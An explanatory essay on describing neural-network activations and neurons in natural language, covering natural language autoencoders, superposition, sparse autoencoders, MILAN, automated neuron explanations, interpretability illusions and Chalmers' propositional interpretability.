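# Natural Language as a Tool for Explaining What Deep Networks Represent

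## Representations, descriptions and what makes a description faithful

Explaining a neural network in natural language means describing the numbers it computes in ordinary sentences. This is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose the training method but not what the network learns from it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them repeatedly, and uses the last list to predict the next word. Nobody can read these lists directly, but a person, or a second model trained for the job, can try to describe in a sentence what a list represents. The hard part is finding out whether the description is right.

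In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the list of numbers that the model had computed at the line break, before it wrote the second line, and passed it to a second model, which did not see the couplet. The second model wrote a description in five short passages. The description concerns a playful verse about an animal and a carrot, and repeatedly mentions a rabbit as the coming punchline. It also mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket, neither of which is in the couplet.

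The description is right only if three things are true: the model's input was a comic verse, the numbers at the line break carried information related to rabbits, and that information influenced the rhyme the model went on to write. Any of these could be true without the others, so we need some vocabulary to distinguish them precisely.

### Activations, features, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running total called the residual stream, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Part of each layer moves information between positions, so the vector at a line break can contain information about the words before it. Another part consists of neurons, which each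 take a weighted sum of their inputs and output a number, often zero when the sum is negative. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, and the target model is the network under study. In the couplet experiment, the activation came from a middle-to-late layer.

Much of the field assumes that properties of the input correspond to directions in the space of activations. In the standard example, from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had its own direction. A direction that responds to a recognisable property is called a feature. The feature's strength on a given input is how far the activation extends along that direction.

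A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read one chosen property off activations. For example, researchers might collect activations from sentences with singular and plural subjects, fit the classifier, and test whether it can sort new cases. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a rich catalogue of information present in activations. The paper also cautions against concluding too much from presence, since a network can hold information that it never uses.

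In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations, rather than reading a property from them, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet. They rewrote the description so that the rabbit became a mouse, "habit" became "house" and the carrots became cheese. They then used another trained model to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target model's activation at the line break. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

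### Why single neurons are often poor units

The obvious way to describe a network in words is to label each neuron, but this works well for only some neurons. Image classifiers contain neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, or to the heads of dogs. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A label listing all four would not help much, because a reader who sees that the neuron is active still can't tell which of them is in the input.

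The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds many more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can use these to represent additional features. Because the directions overlap slightly, a strong feature also looks like a weak presence of several others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that most are absent on most inputs, interference seldom does harm, and a nonlinear step can filter much of it out.

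The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the network stores the number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the strengths of the two features and are never negative. If the features never occur together, both strengths can be recovered exactly, because *f*₁ equals *h* when *h* is positive and *f*₂ equals −*h* when *h* is negative. The readout fails only when both features occur at once, which happens less often as they become rarer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers nearly all of the variance in both, while the best linear decoder still recovers only half.

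*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks find such arrangements through ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress 20 artificial features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct the original values. A linear version always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. So did a version with a nonlinear output when every feature was always present. As the features were made sparser, the nonlinear version began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the two-feature case above. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

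Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, because they can arise in at least two other ways. First, two features at right angles to each other can be rotated 45 degrees away from the two neurons that carry them. Each neuron then responds to both features, but nothing is in superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two dimensions can hold two features. Second, as Bricken and colleagues describe, the training objective can reward mixing. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the input always has exactly one of four equally likely properties, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to the first property, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two properties, the network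 always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Whatever the cause, polysemantic neurons present the same difficulty to anyone trying to label them.

One remedy is to stop treating neurons as the units and to search for directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation **x** as a sum,

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …,

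where the **d**ᵢ are learned directions, the *f*ᵢ(**x**) are their strengths on this input, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features. The directions come without names, so somebody still has to look at the inputs on which a feature is strong and write a phrase for it. They left open whether networks are in some basic sense made of such features or whether features are only a convenient way of describing them afterwards.

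### Plausible and faithful

A phrase describing a feature, or a paragraph describing a whole activation, can read well and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A system trained on explanations written by humans will produce plausible text, but the training does not guarantee that the text is faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the program's reasons. If that account is wrong about the program, it is more harmful because it is convincing.

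They also claim that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". In the couplet, for example, almost anyone who reads the line about grabbing a carrot will think of a rabbit, so a description that mentions a rabbit will fit the reader's expectations and feel right whether or not it matches the model.

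An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) accordingly treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as qualities that need to be measured separately.

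Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of decisions, such as why a classifier called a film review negative. For activations, "faithful" needs a slightly wider sense, in which a description is faithful if it is true of the network's state or computation rather than merely plausible to a reader. Their recommendation to judge faithfulness by degree still applies, because every explanation is an approximation that loses something, and no method could meet a strict standard. A few hundred words cannot hold everything in a vector of several thousand numbers, but one can still ask which of the description's claims are true.

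### Claims about the text, the state and the process

The meaning of "true" depends on what a claim is about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the activation itself, and truths about the whole computation that produced the activation. The rabbit description contains a claim of each kind, but its wording does not distinguish them.

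According to the description, the input contains the heading "Foolish poetry!" This is a claim about the text, so anyone can check it, and the text has no such heading. The error is a confabulation, a fluent claim that its source does not support.

The passage that begins with "Final token 'rabbit'" is false as a claim about the text, since the line ends with "it", but it may well be true as a claim that the activation encodes the idea of a rabbit before the word has appeared anywhere. By Denamganaï's exact definition, an activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every run of the model that could have produced that same activation. Nobody could carry this out as a test, but the definition makes clear that a claim can be true of the text without being true of the activation, because an activation need not encode every detail of its input. The reverse can presumably happen too. Checking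 the couplet shows that no white jacket occurs in it, but doesn't show whether the activation encoded something jacket-like, though nobody has given a reason to think it did.

The same passage also gives possible endings for the verse, such as "Because that's what rabbits do". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a plan, meaning that at the line break the model already represents the word it will rhyme on, and that this representation shapes what it writes next. This claim about the process is stronger than the claim about the state, because a network might encode "rabbit" at the line break and then choose its rhyme by some other route. Shi and colleagues note more generally that a network may not use a feature that words describe well. They place findings about features on a scale from presence in the activations, which a successful probe is enough to show, to an explanation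 of the computation, which requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behaviour.

Only claims about the text can be checked against the transcript. The transcript shows that the model went on to write "rabbit", which is consistent with planning, but it would look the same if the model had chosen the word at the last moment. The steering experiment is better evidence, because changing the activation at the line break also changed the rhyme. It is not decisive, because the edited description was full of the word "mouse", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added vector may simply have made that word more likely everywhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, acknowledges that invented details about a text are easy to catch, but that the same fault in claims about internal reasoning is harder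 to verify. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls certain descriptions "plausible" rather than "true" because there is no ground truth about the underlying computation to compare them with.

This is a problem for the whole approach, because people want descriptions mainly for what they might reveal about the state and the process, but the easily checked claims are ones that a reader of the transcript did not need.

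### Two versions of the thesis

The argument for natural language has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that language can be the general vocabulary for explaining representations. It claims that some sentence or paragraph can express whatever an activation holds, and that a model trained well enough could write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, as an ambition, general-purpose models that translate between text and activations and become the main way researchers work with a network's internals. A researcher could ask such a model what the network represents at a given token, which earlier tokens shaped that representation, or how a proposed steering vector would change behaviour, and get a sensible answer without running the experiment. Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, describes only what an activation encodes at one point. It trains the describing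 model by testing whether the activation can be rebuilt from the model's text.

The weak form holds that language is a useful source of hypotheses. A description suggests that the model is representing a rabbit, and other methods then test whether it is. The same researchers recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming those themes with slower, more resource-intensive methods. The weak form can tolerate a lot of confabulation, as long as true leads are frequent enough to make checking worthwhile. The strong form can't tolerate as much, because people must be able to tell true statements from false ones in a vocabulary used for explanation.

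There are two main opposing views. One is that a statement about a network, however it was produced, counts as an explanation only after someone has made a change to the network based on it and seen the predicted effect. The other is that networks may represent the world in terms people have no words for, in which case a description in existing language will be inaccurate even if it reads well.

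## The case for language over fixed lists of concepts

People explain complicated decision rules to each other in words. A birdwatcher can tell a beginner to look for a small brown bird with a pale stripe over the eye, and the beginner can apply the rule without having heard it before, because it combines familiar words in a new way. Since 2017, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist now at MIT, and several groups of co-authors have argued that language is also well suited to describing networks, because it is open-ended and its parts combine. The usual alternative was to match each neuron to the closest entry in a list of concepts fixed in advance, which limited researchers to concepts that somebody had thought to include.

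### Translating messages between agents

The argument began with messages between software agents, not neurons. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, trained pairs of agents to play cooperative games. In one, two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, although neither can see the other. At each step the agents exchange vectors of numbers, which they learn through reward to use as a code the paper calls neuralese. The cars' success does not show what the code means. The agents might be reporting their coordinates at every step, or only signaling when they enter and leave the intersection.

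A normal translation system learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, and no such pairs exist for neuralese. Andreas and colleagues instead recorded people playing the same games and typing messages to each other. They counted a human message as a good translation of a vector if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. If the speaker observes *x*ₐ and the listener observes *x*ᵦ, Bayes' rule gives the belief that a message *z* produces:

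β(*z*, *x*ᵦ) = *p*(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*ᵦ) ∝ *p*(*z* | *x*ₐ) *p*(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ).

The translator picks the human message that induces beliefs closest to those the vector induces, averaged over the contexts in which the messages are likely. It measures the difference between beliefs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

A small example in the paper shows that matching beliefs is different from producing the right behaviour. One language has a word for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker has a large hexagon in mind, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. "Many" covers the hexagon and a small shape, while "few" covers only a different large shape. If the two many-sided shapes are equally likely, a listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability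 of one half, a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the speaker's belief. "Few" excludes the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite, but it is the only one of the two words that guarantees the correct lever.

Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to both understand the agents and cooperate with them. They also proved a bound on the lost reward in a simplified one-message game with rewards between 0 and 1. If the average divergence is at most *D*, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) in expected reward compared with one who knows the original language.

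The practical results were modest. In the driving game, a model of a human listener guessed from a translated message which of two situations the speaker had been in. It was correct 57% of the time with belief matching, 50% with randomly chosen translations, and 45% with a conventional criterion that picks the sentence people most often produce when the vector occurs. With untranslated human messages, it was correct 77% of the time. Belief matching also did best in two simpler games, which involved identifying colours and pictures of birds. But the translator could only choose among messages that people had already typed. In a talk on the work, Andreas called the result a phrasebook and reported applying the technique to a more ordinary network that encodes an input and reconstructs it.

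### Fixed lists and logical formulas

Work on neurons in image networks started with a fixed list of concepts. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a dataset called Broden, which labels the colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes in each image, mostly pixel by pixel. A neuron in these networks gives an output at every position in an image. Bau and colleagues marked the positions where a neuron's output was in its top 0.5% and compared that region with the regions for 1,197 concepts. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. They labelled the neuron with the best-matching concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04.

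In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters judged 71% of these labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden's words for colours and textures fitted only a minority of the neurons. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks.

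In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept a fixed list of concepts but allowed them to be combined with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised this to 0.17 by adding baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds while excluding football fields. The average IoU across all neurons in the layer rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

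One formula in the first group was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person looking at the images can see that the neuron responds to vertical rails, but Broden has no label for them. So the formula lists things that have rails, and a reader has to work out what they have in common. A free description could be "vertical rails".

Later researchers have loosened some of the limits on formulas. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method from a neuron's highest activations to several ranges of activation. The search keeps only the ten best formulas at each step, so it may miss the best one overall. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem, and puts an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *Open Vocabulary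 Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human annotations with a model's, so that a user can add concepts to the list. This greatly weakens the objection to fixed lists, though somebody still has to think of "vertical rails" before the search can find it.

### How MILAN writes a description

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann, Andreas and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which writes a phrase for each neuron instead of choosing from a fixed list of concepts.

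The method first finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most and masks out everything except the regions where its activation is in the top 1%. These regions are the neuron's exemplars, *E*. Hernandez and colleagues collected exemplars for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models and asked three people per neuron what the regions had in common. They used the 60,000 descriptions to train two models. The first, an image-captioning model, estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe these regions with the phrase *d*. The second, a language model, estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use *d* regardless of the neuron.

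The obvious choice is the description with the highest *p*(*d* | *E*), but people often give descriptions that are accurate and too general. For one neuron they wrote "text", when it responded specifically to text on screens. MILAN therefore looks for high pointwise mutual information,

pmi(*d*; *E*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*),

which is high when the exemplars make a description much more likely than it would otherwise be.

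Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that people shown these exemplars write "text" with probability 0.10 and "text on screens" with probability 0.06, and that over all neurons the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0002. A captioning model would choose "text". But the exemplars make "text" only 5 times as likely as usual, for a score of ln 5 ≈ 1.6, and make "text on screens" 300 times as likely, for a score of ln 300 ≈ 5.7. Choosing the highest score therefore gives the more specific description.

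The full formula tends to produce clumsy phrases because it penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied the second term by 0.2. They used the captioning model to generate 50 likely descriptions, then ranked them by the weighted score. In the example, "text on screens" still wins, with a score of −1.1 against −1.5 for "text". But if its probability given the exemplars were 0.03 instead of 0.06, its score would fall to −1.8 and "text" would win. The weighting thus favours a specific description only when people are reasonably likely to give it.

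On four networks left out of training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than those of any alternative. On one of these, the image classifier AlexNet, MILAN's average BERTScore (a measure of similarity between texts) was 0.38, compared with 0.34 for plain captioning, 0.24 for Network Dissection and 0.01 for logical formulas. The comparison favours methods that write the way people do, and it measures agreement with people who saw only the exemplars. Hernandez and colleagues called it a sanity check and said the real test was whether the descriptions led to useful findings, and they reported three applications.

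The first was an analysis of which neurons matter. They described every neuron in an image classifier, sorted the neurons by a property of their descriptions, and deleted them 2% at a time. Accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted neurons in random order. Deleting neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", did less damage than random deletion.

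They then audited 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs in which faces had been blurred to protect privacy. They used MILAN's descriptions to narrow the search, inspected the candidates by hand, and found 142 neurons that responded to unblurred human faces. The corresponding models trained on ordinary photographs had 213, so blurring had reduced the number by only a third. A few of the remaining face neurons seemed to respond more strongly to the faces of women or of Asian people.

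The last application was editing a classifier that had learned to rely on text written in images. Hernandez and colleagues trained it on ten classes of images, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. In the test images the written name was random and usually wrong, and accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points when those images were also used to decide when to stop deleting. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points. Deleting neurons by the same procedure without regard to their descriptions gained less than 1 point, so the descriptions helped find neurons that influenced the model's decisions.

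MILAN also made mistakes. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes described the surroundings of a highlighted region instead of the region itself.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and check descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 first reads excerpts on which a neuron is highly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the explanation and some text, then predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so no person has to judge whether it sounds right.

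Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht describe in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). It is calculated by replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much GPT-2's predictions change. The score is 1 if the predictions stay the same, and 0 if the simulated values do no better than the neuron's average activation. This took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

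OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the model it studied. According to the company's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and scores fell as the model being explained grew larger. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may be too complicated for a short explanation or may represent ideas for which people have no words. It also acknowledges that the explanations describe only which text activates a neuron. A neuron active on full stops would therefore get the same explanation whether it helped to count sentences or to prepare for a capital letter.

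Polysemantic neurons were one likely cause of the low scores, so Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain. They alternated between explaining a direction and adjusting it to fit the explanation better. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Since the search optimised the score, a high score is not evidence that GPT-2 uses these directions.

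### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders find directions, called features, regardless of how easy they are to explain, and they find far too many for people to label. Researchers have therefore applied the same approach to these features, often with simpler tests than simulation. In detection, a model reads the label and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and a model decides whether they fit the label. If the label is the tight end position in American football, the model should accept marks around "tight end" and reject marks around "about".

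*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates how practice has moved beyond using only the strongest activations. The model that writes a label receives up to ten excerpts on which the feature is strongest and five from each quarter of its range. Two models from different companies write labels and test each other's labels on separate articles. The test includes ordinary excerpts on which the feature is inactive and a harder group on which a similar feature is active. If a feature responds only to football, the label "sports" might pass on the ordinary excerpts but would probably fail on the harder ones.

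Researchers may soon be able to label features without excerpts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to write an explanation of it. They report that the trained model can explain features it was not trained on, including features from other sparse autoencoders, and that a small adapter extends it to features from other language models.

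Better scores are hard to interpret, though. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the labelling pipeline, which would make scores from different studies hard to compare. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns structural shortcuts in the evaluation data that allow an explanation to be scored without using its content. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and conclude that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge whether sparse autoencoders work. They separately assess whether features are meaningful to people, reflect the network's mechanism, and are useful for changing its behaviour.

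A larger dictionary of features doesn't necessarily contain more meaningful ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching feature changed. In the image models they studied, a larger dictionary could worsen the match between features and attributes, and moderate sizes did best.

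### Meanings that change with the dataset

All of these methods except SAEVerbalizer infer a meaning from examples, so the meaning can depend on which examples the researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a 2018 language model. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that seemed well supported.

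Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran a larger test with about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or direction or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Random directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

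They give three reasons for the illusion. First, each dataset covers a narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if that direction does not represent it. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of cases and another in 92%.

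The result for random directions contrasts with an earlier one from Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of an image network's last convolutional layer, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. They concluded that individual neurons were special. The networks and measures differ, but part of the contrast may come from the vocabulary. Network Dissection could only match units to concepts on its list, while Bolukbasi's annotators could name anything that ten sentences had in common. Open-ended descriptions can capture features such as vertical rails, but they can also describe coincidences.

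Explanations drawn from fixed lists also depend on data. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) reports that altering the images used for Network Dissection, without changing the network, could change every label for an object, part, scene or material. Labels for colours and textures were more robust.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. They also found some directions whose meaning was consistent across all four of their datasets, with particular words becoming steadily more or less common along each direction. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial reply to their criticism. It studies neurons that promote a particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently, and takes its examples from a varied collection of texts. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for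 a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

Another response is to stop relying on the examples in a dataset. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which a model proposes an image, generates or edits it, observes the neuron's activation and plans another test. On artificial neurons whose correct descriptions the researchers knew, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to ones written by people. People can also check labels over a neuron's full range of activations, but this takes work. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, budgeted for three raters on each of 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 for each label, and still expected an error of 20 to 25% in the estimated correlation.

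### Testing labels by observation and intervention

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best GPT-2 labels, sampled from those that scored at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the phrases the label describes and on no others. For each label, they generated 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put them in sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

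The labels' precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases their labels described. Recall was 0.50, so the labels covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Within this group, the correlation between GPT-4 score and accuracy was slightly negative, at −0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron does not respond to "2001".

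The second test checked whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. GPT-2 correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into the 2023 run should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and places. They swapped the activations of increasingly large groups of neurons, starting with those that GPT-4 had most confidently labelled with the concept, and counted how often the output changed as expected.

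Groups of neurons chosen by label did about as well as groups chosen at random on most tasks. Groups chosen by labels for numbers did better than chance, but far worse than groups chosen because their activations best tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked those words accounted for 80% of the effect. The information was therefore in identifiable groups of neurons that the labels mostly didn't pick out. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

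Bills and colleagues had claimed only that their labels described when neurons were active, so the intervention tested a stronger claim. The low precision and recall do count against their original claim. It is less clear how much either result counts against language itself, because Huang and colleagues also doubt that single neurons are the right unit, and even a perfect description of the wrong unit would fail to predict behaviour. MILAN's editing experiment shows that researchers can sometimes use descriptions to find neurons that affect a network's behaviour, at least when the target is as simple as written text and they can choose among 300 candidates.

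Huang and colleagues also object that the labels are vague. A label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks, and over 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Readers could not ask the system that produced the labels what it meant, as they could ask a person. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better.

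Mu and Andreas's formulas already have much of that precision. Given labelled images, a program can check exactly where "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is true. But every term needs a definition or a set of labelled examples, which is why one formula described vertical rails in terms of cradles and buses. Automated tests partly remedy vague natural-language labels, because a scoring model has to determine whether each excerpt fits. That settles what a label means for one test, but another model may apply it differently. Having two models test each other's labels at least shows whether a label is usable by a model other than the one that wrote it.

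## The case for describing whole activations rather than single neurons

A label for a neuron or feature summarises when that neuron or feature is active across a dataset. Someone investigating a particular reply usually wants to know what the model represented at one point in one conversation. A sparse autoencoder helps by listing the features present in a single activation, but the list does not show how those features relate to each other. Several groups have therefore tried to get a model to describe the whole activation in sentences.

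### What a list of features leaves out

When a language model reads "the dog bit the man", a sparse autoencoder might decompose its activation into features for dogs, men and biting. It might produce the same features for "the man bit the dog", because a sum of features has no order. The two activations presumably differ, since language models can answer questions about who was bitten. If the features and their strengths are the same for both sentences, the difference must lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

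A better dictionary of features could help. It could have one feature for each complete event, but 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs allow 100 million statements of the form "the X verbed the Y". Using two features for each noun, one for the doer and one for the receiver, and one for each verb would take only 2,100. That would distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". But it fails on "the dog bit the man and the cat scratched the boy", because the list of active features contains two doers, two receivers and two verbs without showing which belong together. A sentence avoids this problem because grammar ties each noun to its verb.

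Describing an activation in full sentences also creates a risk, because a fluent sentence about a bite has to specify who bit whom, even if the activation doesn't settle it. With a list such as "dog, bite, man", readers can at least see that the question is open.

### Chalmers on explaining models by propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes conceptual from propositional interpretability. In the first, researchers look for the concepts a system is using, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. In the second, they look for propositions, which can be true or false, and for the system's attitude to each of them. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and we can't tell which from the concepts alone.

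We also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition. A system that represents the proposition that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group might believe it, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument, and each would lead to different behaviour. Chalmers argues that we explain other people mainly through what they believe and want, and that we will need something similar for AI systems.

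David Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which one system records another's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log would have to include only the attitudes that are currently active, or only the most important ones.

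To decide whether a log entry is correct, we need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers draws on two principles from the philosophy of mind. According to the information principle, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present, under suitable conditions. According to the use principle, it represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats. Probes mostly rely on information, and steering relies on use. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone, since information works well for perception but poorly for abstractions such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open.

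He then assesses four existing methods, starting with causal tracing. Researchers corrupt part of the input and restore the original activations piece by piece to find which ones the model needs to produce a fact. They can then edit the layer they find so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", so the edit may not have changed anything as general as a belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which somebody has to choose beforehand.

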